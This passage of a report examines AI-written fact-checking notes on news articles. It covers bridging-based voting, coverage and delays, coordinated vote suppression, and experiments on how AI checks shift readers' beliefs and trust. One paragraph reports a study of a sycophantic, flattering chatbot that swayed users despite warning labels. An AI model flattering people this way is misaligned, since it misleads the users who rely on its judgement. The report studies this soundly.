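To reach 0.40, the note needs approval from 87% of Dan's side with 100 votes and 81% with 1,000 votes. The figure never falls below 80%, so about a fifth of one side, or a tenth of all raters, can keep an accurate note hidden for as long as they reject it. DiResta calls this a veto on a basic fact-check. Giving each side a veto is defensible when a note is about whether a headline is fair, but much harder to defend when it is about a published vote count.

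DiResta's own bot later submitted a note on a viral rumour that Talarico was in a mental institution. FactCheck.org called the rumour false and linked it to Talarico's absence from the campaign trail. Claims like this are likely to be even harder to settle by vote than claims about Los Angeles County's results, which the county publishes. No public record would show that Talarico was not in an institution, so a sceptical rater would have to trust the campaign or a journalist.

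### How many false claims get a note

Los Angeles was an extreme case, but most false political claims on X have no visible note. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, collected posts with false claims about the midterms and found notes on only 13 of them (6.9%), according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). NewsGuard attributed at least four false claims to Elon Musk, and none of them had a note.

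On Election Day in 2024, 29% of the checkable posts in a sample collected by Indicator had a helpful note. A third of the helpful notes in the sample were on posts with nothing to check. A dog picture from JD Vance was one of the three posts that attracted the most notes.

The figures are similar for natural disasters. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, looked at popular false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found visible notes on 10% of them.

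Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, compared platforms using posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. On X, 20.5% of these posts had a note. On Instagram, which Meta owns, 3.0% did, and the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York.

| Posts | Share with a visible note |
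|---|---|
| Checkable posts on X, Election Day 2024 | 29% |
| Posts on X that AFP debunked | 20.5% |
| False claims about the 2024 hurricanes | 10% |
| False claims about the 2026 midterms on X | 6.9% |
| Posts on Instagram that AFP debunked | 3.0% |

The samples differ too much for a ranking, but they all point to low coverage. Partisan subjects do worst because of how the formula works. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), which surveys four years of the programme, cites research reporting that accurate notes are less likely to reach helpful status the more polarising their subject is.

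A Meta spokesperson told Indicator that the company now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under its former US fact-checking programme, and that its notes system is much newer than X's and needs time to become established. Meta has begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, does not consider notes an adequate replacement for fact-checking.

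Meta's figure and the 3% can both be right, because volunteers and professionals write about different things. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. About a quarter (1,669) were about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. Many others offered opinions or context that readers didn't need.

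A news overlay could easily end up in the same position, with thousands of notes but few on the articles that matter most. Its operator should measure coverage against a list of misleading articles compiled by someone else. It should also publish failed notes, as X does, which allowed DiResta to examine the Los Angeles case. Meta's public dashboard shows only the successful notes, about 40 of an average of 240 a day.

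### Notes that arrive after the readers have left

Half of a post's reposts on X come within about six hours, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). A note that takes the average 26 hours therefore misses most of them. Some very late notes raise that average, but the median delay ISD found was still more than 15 hours. In ISD's hurricane sample, the few notes that appeared took an average of 46 hours. Laprevotte cites studies in which about 80% of the engagement with a post came before its note became visible.

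News articles also get many of their readers early, though readership falls faster for a breaking story than for a long feature. The table assumes that half of an article's readers arrive in the first 6 or 12 hours, and half of the remaining readers in each later period of the same length.

| Note appears after | Readers still to come (half arrive in 6 hours) | Readers still to come (half arrive in 12 hours) |
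|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 hour | 89% | 94% |
| 3 hours | 71% | 84% |
| 15 hours | 18% | 42% |
| 26 hours | 5% | 22% |

OpenErrata needs about five minutes for a check, without a vote. If a note on a breaking story took as long to appear as the average note on X, nearly everybody would read the story without seeing the note.

A faster AI writer solves only part of this, because the readers are also the voters. Suppose an article brings in ten votes and a note needs six. If the same share of readers votes throughout, 60% of them have already read the article by the sixth vote, whether that takes an hour or a week, and only the other 40% see the note. If the article brings in 100 votes and the note needs 36, then 64% see it. So an overlay on an article with a modest readership can reach most readers only if it needs very few votes or gets them from people other than ordinary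 readers, such as a panel of volunteers who vote as soon as a note is ready.

The extension could also help people who read an article before it had a note. It could keep a list of recently read articles on the reader's own computer and alert the reader when one of them gets a note. The operator wouldn't need to see the list.

### Organised voting

Raters may reject a correct note because they don't believe it, but a group can also agree to vote it down. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. Laprevotte also cites research that found accounts can manipulate the bridging rule to get notes approved, by faking agreement between the two sides. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists an investigation of a reported case, titled *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*.

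A rough calculation makes the lower end of that range plausible. A note with 57 favourable votes (the median number of ratings for published notes on X) and an average residual of 0.5 scores 0.43 and passes. If three raters whom the formula classifies as neutral then vote "not helpful", each with a residual of −0.5, the score falls to 0.39 and the note disappears, although only 5% of the 60 votes are negative.

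A small overlay would be even more exposed. If it ran X's code with about ten ratings per note, a note with ten favourable votes would also score 0.43. One hostile vote would cut that to 0.36, so a single determined reader could hide almost any note.

Raters can have this kind of influence without coordinating. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reruns X's published algorithm with different groups of raters to examine those who vote far more than everyone else. On a news overlay, a few enthusiasts may cast most of the votes in the first year.

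One defence is to filter out unreliable raters, as X already does, but this discards many votes. Bertani and colleagues show that only 2,171 of 12,813 raters in X's data for March to September 2022 passed the filters. At that rate, an overlay with 500 raters would be left with about 85. Filtering raters by their agreement with the result also excludes honest dissenters, and if an organised group has already influenced the results, the filter may remove its opponents.

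Requiring a track record is safer. X requires one before people can write notes, so replacing a removed account is slow. A patient group could still build a good record on uncontroversial notes about scams and fake photos, then use it on the few political notes it cares about. The operator should therefore judge a rater's record on politics separately from their record on other topics.

Laprevotte's precedent rule has a built-in margin of one strongly negative vote. If an operator raised the margin to five, undoing a note's approval would take more than five hostile votes, provided the raters' estimated generosity and the list of precedents stayed the same. Fewer notes would pass, however, and those that did would have to wait for more support. The margin protects only notes that have already passed, so a group could still stop a note by voting early.

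Choosing voters at random would make it harder for an organised group to target a note. If anyone can vote on any note, a group with 5% of an overlay's users can supply most of the votes on one. If the software instead invites a random sample of users to rate each disputed note, the group will supply about 5% of the votes, as long as its members are no more likely to reply than other users. In practice they would be more likely to reply, so the operator would also have to persuade ordinary users to respond.

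### Voting before and after the bridging rule

The bridging rule might also make voters less partisan, since a one-sided campaign no longer gets a note published. Bertani and colleagues tested this by running the same formula on English-language votes from before and after Twitter replaced its supermajority rule on 28 February 2022. The data covered 8,805 notes, over the eight months before the change and the seven months after it.

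The estimated viewpoints of both raters and notes were less sharply divided into two camps after the change. This was also true of people who had voted in both periods, so newcomers don't explain all of it. The researchers then mapped how contributors had voted on each other's notes. A measure of how neatly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. The share of relationships between contributors that were mostly negative rose from 32% to 39%, but party lines explained less of the dislike.

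The researchers suggest that some of the negativity may come from rewarding raters for matching the final result. One obvious flaw is enough to justify a "not helpful" vote, but a careful rater has to check that the sources support the note before voting "helpful".

It is unclear whether the notes got better. Outside evaluators scored 80 notes from each period, with ten people rating each note. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance. The formula's estimate of helpfulness hardly changed. Under the new rule, X gained broader agreement but decided the status of fewer notes than under the old one.

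This was not an experiment, and the number of raters doubled between the periods, so something other than the rule may have caused the change. The change also happened four years before the Los Angeles primary. Raters can become less partisan on average and still deadlock over the claim their side most wants to believe.

### Agreement or coverage

An overlay that shows notes only when readers agree on them will leave many disputed claims without a note, but one that shows notes without that agreement can't be presented as neutral.

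The main reason to require agreement is trust. In a 2019 survey that Bertani and colleagues cite, about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, and Republicans were much more likely to think so than Democrats. DiResta still supports Community Notes, despite the Los Angeles case, because people who distrust institutions can see a correction from the crowd as legitimate. An overlay especially needs that legitimacy because it has to keep raters from both sides. If conservatives uninstall the extension after a run of notes they consider unfair, the bridging rule stops working on every other subject too. The vote also catches some of the AI writer's mistakes.

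But showing no note also has political effects. Readers of those Los Angeles posts saw no correction, which benefited the people spreading the claim. If a faction learns that it can block notes by refusing to accept evidence, it has an incentive to keep refusing. The requirement therefore rewards the side that ignores public records, even on claims those records can settle.

Showing notes without a vote would fix this and be much faster. But the operator would then decide by itself which political claims are wrong, a role that social networks tried to give up. It would also be responsible for every error in the research. For example, X's collaborative note on the Los Angeles screenshot would have gone straight to readers under X's name, with a link to NBC News.

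The simplest compromise is to show unrated notes with a label such as "proposed, not yet rated". A label at the top of the card is easy to crop out of a screenshot, though. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard told CJR that the wrongly dated Boston protest note was the first case she could remember of a note spreading a false claim through screenshots before raters had finished rating it. The warning should therefore be part of the note's own text.

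An overlay could also distinguish between notes that lack votes and notes on which voters disagree. The first kind may simply be bad, and there is little reason to show it to everyone. A deadlocked note has at least had a hearing, and readers may want to know that people are arguing about the claim. For Los Angeles, the overlay might have shown this:

> County results for this update list 21,870 new votes for Pratt, 12,850 for Bass and 9,521 for Raman. Raters disagree about whether this note is helpful. Source: Los Angeles County registrar.

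This gives the figures without accusing anyone of lying, and a reader can check it in a minute. It would still annoy people who believe the county invented the figures. It could also be abused, because a group that can't get a false note approved might settle for having it displayed as disputed. To prevent that, the operator could restrict such notes to official records and have a person confirm each figure.

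When an overlay's raters can't agree, it could instead link to a published fact-check and name the organisation responsible. Readers who distrust PolitiFact, for example, would then know when a judgement was PolitiFact's. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* saw community notes and AI writers as tools that could support their work but not replace it. Linking works only for claims that professionals have already checked, which excludes most local news and nearly everything in its first few hours.

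Showing a public record even when readers are deadlocked over a note seems justified for vote counts, dates and the text of laws. It would be much harder to justify for missing context, because those disputes are often about which facts matter, and public records don't settle that. Designers of an overlay should probably accept that some articles that mislead in this way will go without a note.

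## What notes do to readers' beliefs and trust

A note can be accurate, quick and popular with raters without changing what readers believe. There seems to be no randomised trial of sourced notes on news articles, so the best evidence comes from experiments on partly similar tools: a browser extension that rates news sites, AI checks under headlines, and notes under social media posts.

### Ratings beside news links

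NewsGuard sells a browser extension that puts a coloured shield next to news links in search results and social media feeds. Its journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether the site corrects its errors and avoids deceptive headlines. Sites that score at least 60 get a green shield, and lower-scoring sites get a red one.

In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested the extension on a broad sample of Americans in the summer of 2020. They encouraged a randomly chosen group of participants to install it. Both surveys were completed by 3,337 people, and 968 let the researchers record which websites they visited.

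After three to four weeks, the shields had no measurable effect on average. People didn't move to more reliable sites, and every estimated change was below 0.08 standard deviations (0.2 is usually considered a small effect). Belief in false stories about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement changed by less than 0.03 standard deviations, and trust in the media changed by less than 0.05.

Most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% of those whose browsing was recorded hadn't visited a single unreliable site in the weeks before the trial. Among the 10% who read the least reliable news, the average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in the following two weeks, after NewsGuard started charging and the shields lost their colours. Perhaps these people had learned which sites to avoid. This result is tentative, though, because the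 researchers hadn't planned the analysis and a tenth of the 968 participants is fewer than 100 people.

The trial provides little evidence about whether a good note can correct a belief, because it tested shields showing ratings of whole outlets rather than notes on individual claims. CNN, Fox News and The Washington Post all had green shields, so a misleading story in any of them would have carried a mark of reliability. Participants also answered survey questions about widely circulated statements that they may never have seen next to a shield.

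The NewsGuard study shows that user satisfaction is poor evidence of an effect. Of the participants who installed NewsGuard, 94% felt neutral or positive about it. Readers could give an overlay excellent reviews even if its notes change nobody's mind.

### When an AI check is right, wrong or unsure

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested a format closer to an overlay, with an AI check directly under each headline. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. One group saw only the headlines. A second also saw ChatGPT's checks, a third could click to see them, and a fourth saw checks written by a person.

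The model was ChatGPT 3.5, working without web search. It was good at rejecting false headlines but rarely confirmed true ones:

| | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. ChatGPT's checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The human checks raised it by 18 points.

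Some of ChatGPT's answers made readers' beliefs less accurate. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it was unsure about them. ChatGPT correctly called many false headlines false, but this did not significantly change belief in them.

The comparison somewhat favours the human checks. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data and counted "unsure" as wrong, found that the human checks gave the right verdict on every headline and ChatGPT on 52%. The human checks also opened with a plain verdict and said whether the publisher was trustworthy. The researchers collected responses to the human checks about a year later, and told only the ChatGPT groups who had written the checks. The 18 points are therefore probably due more to the human checks' accuracy and clarity than to the fact that people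 wrote them.

When the checks were optional, about half of the participants opened nearly all of them and the other half opened only a few. People who opened a check on a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe it than people who didn't, even though the check labeled it false. Reading the check probably didn't cause the difference. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people may have made up their minds first and then looked for confirmation. This is a problem for tools that check a claim only when a reader asks something like "Is this true?"

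### What newer models changed

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested the same idea with GPT 5.1 and live web search. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a scale from 1 to 5, then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and cited its sources.

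The bot gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on its version and on whether the headlines were true. The table shows the average change in trust in the first and second experiments.

| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

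The newer model was right far more often, and people followed its verdicts whether they were right or wrong. A mistaken "false" label lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct "true" label raised it.

One bot drew on left-leaning outlets and the other on right-leaning ones, and the prompts instructed each to reflect the corresponding outlook. These political leanings made surprisingly little difference. In the first experiment, correct confirmations of true headlines were less effective when both the headline and the bot seemed politically distant from the reader, but there was no such pattern for false headlines.

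The effects would probably be smaller on a news page, because readers can ignore a card, whereas participants had to talk to the bot before they could give their second rating. Nobody rated the headlines twice without a check in between, so some people may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it. The false headlines also came from fact-checking sites, and the bot was instructed to cite such sites where possible, so the answer was often already online.

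In a second trial, reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and also found that beliefs improved, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checkers. Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes a smaller study in which 67 people judged news items over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help.

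Web search has also helped models handle breaking news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on BBC stories published the same day. The best got more than 90% right when they could choose from a list of answers, though their accuracy fell 11–13% without the list. These questions tested whether a chatbot could find what the BBC had reported, but a fact-checker also has to notice when a report is wrong.

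### How often a note has to be right

The figures from He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how accurate an overlay must be to do more good than harm if it only flags claims as false. In the first experiment, a correct "false" verdict lowered trust in a false headline by 0.78 points, and a mistaken one lowered trust in a true headline by 0.96.

If 77 of every 100 notes are right, as in the earlier example of a cautious model, the notes remove 60 points of misplaced trust and create 22 points of misplaced doubt. If only 45 are right, as with the less cautious model, they remove 35 points of misplaced trust and create 53 points of misplaced doubt. The two effects are equal when about 55% of notes are right.

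The 55% threshold assumes that misplaced doubt and misplaced trust are equally bad, and that claims within articles behave like headlines. An operator should aim for much higher precision, since a newspaper has good reason to object to a tool that is wrong about it almost half the time. But precision on a real mix of articles can easily fall below 55%, which would leave readers worse informed than if they hadn't installed the overlay.

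The effects of notes that express uncertainty are harder to predict. In the ChatGPT experiment, such notes raised belief in false headlines, while GPT 5.1's "unverifiable" verdicts mostly lowered trust. The January note on the Chicago Tribune's headline would be one of these, because investigators had not yet reached a conclusion. Some readers might find that reassuring, while others might suspect that officials are hiding something.

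None of these experiments tested such a note on a true but misleading headline. A test would need to ask participants whether investigators have found that the vaccine caused the death, not whether they believe the headline, which is accurate.

### Explanations work better than flags

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, tested whether a note's explanation matters. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw only the posts. For the others, each misleading post carried either a flag saying that experts had judged it misleading, a flag saying that community fact-checkers had, or a real community note explaining the problem.

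Both scales in the table run from 0 to 100. The last column shows how much more misleading people rated the misleading posts, compared with the group that saw no checks.

| Type of check | Trust in the check | Increase in perceived misleadingness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 59 | 7.1 points |
| Community flag | 57 | 6.0 points |
| Community note | 63 | 9.6 points |

Notes did best on both measures, for supporters of both parties. Biden supporters trusted notes more (68) than Trump supporters did (58), but Trump supporters still trusted a note more than a flag. People were more doubtful of any check when the post suited their own politics.

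The advantage is modest, and every note in the experiment had already passed X's vote, so an AI writer's unfiltered notes might do worse. Still, the result favours a card with two sentences and a link over a red underline alone. OpenErrata's underline works more like a flag until the reader hovers over it.

Telling readers to look things up for themselves could backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that people who searched the web to assess a false article could become more likely to believe it. A note should therefore include the evidence itself.

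The timing of a note may also matter. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed people "true" or "false" tags before, during or after they read 36 headlines, and tested their beliefs a week later. Research summarised in *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning* suggests that a label may work better and for longer when it appears immediately after a false headline than when it appears alongside it. An overlay could try this by opening a card only after the reader has scrolled past the sentence it checks. The effect would need to be measured over weeks, because the effects of corrections often fade within days or weeks, according to studies cited in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*.

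### Why fewer reposts don't prove fewer believers

The largest effects in this field come from X itself. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. Because they couldn't assign notes at random, they compared each noted post with a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the mix closely matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts up to the time its note appeared.

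After a note appeared, the post gained 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than expected, but only 13.5% fewer views. Over the post's whole life, the reduction in reposts was 11.6%, because many people had shared it before the note arrived. Speed made a large difference:

| Note appeared after | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 4.3% |
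| More than 47 hours | 0.1% |

The reduction after a note was also smaller for text-only posts (38%) than for posts with a single image (51%), which is slightly discouraging for news articles.

Other estimates vary widely. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that one team first reported a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Late notes may explain part of the difference, since a note that appears after most of the sharing has happened can greatly reduce the rest but barely change the total.

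Even a reliable estimate of reposts would be a poor guide to what readers of an article believe. The noted posts averaged 2.73 million views and 1,975 reposts, so fewer than one view in a thousand led to a repost. Repost counts give almost no information about everyone else who saw the note.

Reposting is also public, so somebody who sees a note may keep believing the post but not share it for fear of looking foolish. Slaughter and colleagues warn that fewer reposts may not mean less support. Reading an article is private, so readers have no such embarrassment to avoid. In the ChatGPT experiment, correct confirmations made people 11 points more willing to share true headlines without significantly increasing belief in them. X has reported from an internal analysis that people who see a note are less likely to agree with the post. This evidence is more relevant, but it comes from the company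 that runs the notes.

An overlay would also have much less effect on sharing, because most people who share an article wouldn't see the note. If 0.5% of readers have the extension, and a note cuts their sharing by 46%, total sharing falls by about 0.2%. The case for an overlay therefore depends on what it does for the people who install it.

### What readers conclude from a page without notes

Marking some false headlines can make unmarked ones seem more accurate. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, in which 5,271 Americans judged 24 headlines, half of them false. In one group, six of the 12 false headlines carried a "disputed" warning. That group judged those six somewhat less accurate than the control group did, but judged the unmarked headlines, including the false ones, somewhat more accurate.

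It can be reasonable to trust an article more because it has no notes. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all articles contain an error and that the overlay catches 80% of those. Out of 100 checked articles, 50 have no error and no note, 40 have an error and a note, and 10 have an error that the overlay missed. So 50 of the 60 articles without notes are free of errors, and the reader can be 83% confident in any one of them. But if nobody has checked the article, the figure is still 50%. OpenErrata shows nothing whether an article was checked and no errors were found or it was never checked, so its readers can't tell which figure applies.

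The same paper tested a remedy in a second experiment, which measured 1,568 people's willingness to share headlines. Some participants saw "true" labels on some true headlines as well as "false" labels on some false ones. For them, the implied truth effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, because they no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check.

Later evidence is mixed. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, "false" labels on some headlines had no significant effect on how people judged unlabelled true ones. An experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) found an effect similar to the original one, but with pictures. When AI-generated images carried labels, people became more receptive to false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. Slaughter and colleagues couldn't test for the effect in their data from X.

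The effect is probably small in a social media feed, where few people expect every post to have been checked. It could be larger for an overlay, because users install it to check pages. An easy remedy is for the extension's icon to show "not checked" or "checked at 14:10, no errors found". It shouldn't show "true", because the model misses errors, and in the GPT 5.1 experiments a mistaken "true" increased trust in false headlines.

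Confirming accurate reporting could be valuable in itself. According to the meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, people tend to err towards doubting news. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, the human checks improved discernment mainly by raising belief in true headlines by almost 16 points, while belief in false ones hardly changed. An overlay with only critical notes may therefore miss much of the possible benefit.

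### What a correction does to trust in the newspaper

Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, examined how an outlet's reputation changes when people learn of its mistake. They showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed containing a false story from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) about a man who claimed to have been an executioner for ISIS. Participants then saw a second feed with a retraction from the CBC, criticism of the story from a third party, both, or neither. The table shows changes on four-point scales.

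| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Third party's criticism | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, criticism first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

Among people who saw no correction, 63% thought the CBC's claim was somewhat or very accurate. This fell to 53% among those who saw a third party criticize the claim, and to 19% among those who saw the CBC retract it. An overlay also comes from a third party.

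A good note should do better than the criticism in this experiment, which was about the broadcaster's reliance on such an unreliable source and included no evidence that the story was false. But an admission from the outlet will be hard to match. Once a newspaper has corrected an article, the overlay should probably replace its note with a link to the correction, because people who saw both the criticism and the retraction ended up less well informed than those who saw only the retraction.

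The loss of trust was small and about the same size whichever message came first. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, told News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) that an outlet that stays silent is "going to take the hit anyway" and will have a less well-informed audience. That is a good argument for newspapers to correct their own mistakes.

Whether lower trust in a newspaper is bad depends on whether the newspaper deserves it. One note about a serious error may give readers a more realistic view of the paper. Over months, though, an overlay could mislead readers about which newspapers are careless. It would check the most popular papers most often, so those papers would collect the most notes even if their error rates were lower than other papers'. Showing how many of each paper's articles the overlay has checked would help readers account for this.

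Nobody seems to have measured how readers' trust changes after they see dozens of notes. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that receiving notes on X doesn't cause people to lose followers, which suggests that the damage to trust may be limited. However, people don't have to do anything to remain subscribers or followers, so they may stay but trust the source less. The NewsGuard trial found no change in trust in the media, but the ratings it tested were mostly favourable.

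Correcting a claim can also make readers distrust the corrector. In two studies reported by PsyPost, people distrusted journalists who debunked false claims more than journalists who confirmed true ones. Trust in the confirming articles was fairly high. This is another reason for an overlay to show when it has found nothing wrong.

### "Written by AI" and "approved by readers"

People generally trust something less when they learn that AI was involved. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a series of 13 experiments in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in whoever disclosed it. It also cites a study of disclosures on news articles, in which people said they preferred detailed disclosures. Those disclosures led them to check sources more, but also to trust the articles less and subscribe less.

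A text's label can affect trust separately from the text itself. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied the two independently. People trusted text by a language model more than text by a human when both were labelled as AI (3.78 against 3.56), but labelling a text as AI rather than human lowered trust by about 0.15 points.

Fact-checks may be an exception, because some readers regard a machine as less biased than a journalist. In an experiment by Horne, warnings attributed to AI worked better than warnings from other sources on people with little trust in news organisations, the group professional fact-checkers find hardest to reach. On X, too, raters who knew that a note came from AI found it at least as helpful as a human one.

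Which AI writes the note may matter more. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. An overlay that uses a model with a political reputation could therefore lose readers on one side because of the model's name, even if its notes are fair. Hiding the name would be a poor solution because readers would feel deceived if they found out.

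An AI label also can't be relied on to protect readers from wrong notes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot. A plain AI label made no measurable difference. Stronger warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but had little effect on how much it swayed them. Personal advice is very different from fact-checking, but "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a card probably won't protect readers much either.

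There is less evidence on labels about voting. The closest study is Drolsbach and colleagues' comparison of flags, in which people trusted the community's judgement slightly less than the experts', but the community flag didn't say that people who usually disagree had approved it. An operator could easily test this by showing the same notes with four different labels: no source, "written by AI", "approved by readers", and "approved by readers who usually disagree". Half the notes should be wrong, because a label that makes people trust every note more would also make the wrong ones more convincing.

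## Adoption, author consent and legal risk for notes on other people's pages

People have tried to add public notes to web pages since the web's first years, but no attempt has attracted many news readers. Marc Andreessen, who co-invented the early browser Mosaic, wanted its users to be able to annotate every page. According to *Genius quietly laid off a bunch of its engineers*, Newton's 2017 report on a later attempt, the web couldn't yet support this and the Mosaic team gave up. Later developers solved most of the technical problems, but they had much more trouble finding people to write and read the notes, and some writers objected to having notes on their pages.

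### Five tools and what became of them

The W3C, the web's standards body, built a working system called Annotea. It kept notes on separate servers, and the browser merged them into a page when somebody opened it (Kahan, Koivunen and colleagues, 2001). Anyone with access to a server could write notes, whether or not the page's author knew. Readers chose which servers to consult and could hide notes by writer, type or server. The 2001 paper gives no number of users, but there were probably few, because the W3C's version ran in Amaya, a browser it had made for testing new standards. In February 2005 somebody asked on a mailing list whether Annotea was still active, because little seemed to have happened since 2003. Koivunen (2005) apologised for being too busy programming for Firefox to update the project's pages.

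Hypothesis has done far better, mostly by finding a different audience. One of its early uses closely resembled a fact-checking overlay. In January 2016, seven climate scientists annotated a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, pointing out its spin and selective evidence, as Dale (2016) reports in *Genius Web Annotator vs. One Young Woman With a Blog*. They belonged to Climate Feedback, a Hypothesis group in which only selected experts can write. But most of the growth came from universities. Hypothesis' *5 Million Annotations* reported over 215,000 users in 2019, or about 23 notes each, and activity dipped during academic breaks. By June 2025 there were 80 million notes, which Santilli (2025), in *What We Learned from 80 Million Annotations (and Why It Matters)*, describes as the work of students and instructors. Colleges pay for a version that runs inside their course software, according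 to ITHAKA, a non-profit that invested $2.5 million in Hypothesis. The operator of a news overlay can't require readers to write notes, as a teacher can with students.

Genius, a site where fans explain song lyrics, raised $56.9 million on the promise of annotating the whole internet. In January 2015 it began testing a web annotator that let anyone write notes on any page, using an extension or typing "genius.it/" before the page's address. More than two years later, the Chrome extension had 12,320 users. About 10,000 people a month wrote annotations anywhere on Genius, which had 62 million monthly visits. Genius hired an editor to promote notes on the news but didn't replace them when they left after seven months. A former employee told Newton that no one seemed to use Genius unless the employee sent them a link. In January 2017 Genius laid off a quarter of its staff and turned to video.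 It later discontinued the extension.

CaptainFact does a similar job for YouTube videos. Volunteers add a video, pull out its statements and confirm or refute them, and anyone with the extension sees the results on the video itself, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide (2022). The Chrome version fell from 4,000 users in April 2025 to 3,000 by July 2026, and its developer had not updated it since April 2023. The Firefox version has another 726 users. These users mostly watch different videos, so the volunteers' work on any one video reaches few of them.

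Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and David Karger of MIT built the TrustNet extension as a research project, and it has been tested only in a small trial. Readers mark a page as accurate or inaccurate and can give their reasons. Other readers see an assessment only if they have chosen to trust or follow the person who made it. In the trial, 32 people each had to assess two items a day for two weeks, or at most 896 assessments in total. They often picked home improvement tips or celebrity gossip, according to MIT's *New tool empowers users to fight online misinformation*. Volunteers who choose what to assess may therefore leave much of the news unchecked.

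*A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (2024) describes the design, which builds on an earlier platform where people named the users they trusted. Relying on assessors each reader trusts is nearly the opposite of the bridging rule. It works as soon as a reader has one trusted assessor, with no minimum number of votes, but people may end up hearing only from their own side. The researchers acknowledge this danger and suggest recommending assessors such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

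### Few readers, few writers

All five tools relied on people to write the notes. Someone who installs an overlay and finds nothing on the first 20 pages will probably remove it, which leaves fewer readers for the people writing notes, and they will stop if nobody reads their work. Suppose again that an article has 100,000 readers and 0.5% of them have the extension. If those 500 people write at Genius's rate of one in 6,200, the overlay gets about one note for every 12 such articles.

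A language model removes this half of the problem because it can write notes on the first day, even for an article that only one user has opened. Purnell found that language models didn't seem to discourage human writers on X at first.

An overlay still needs readers to vote on the model's notes. In the earlier example, X's formula required 36 votes on an article with 100,000 readers. If 2% of users vote, 1,800 of those readers, or 1.8%, must have the extension. In a country with 200 million news readers, that means 3.6 million users, nearly 300 times as many as Genius's extension had. A small overlay could require only six votes, but it would still need 600,000 users. Starting with a single newspaper is more realistic. If the paper has a million regular readers, 18,000 users would be enough even with X's requirement, although they may not disagree with one another enough for the bridging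 rule to mean much.

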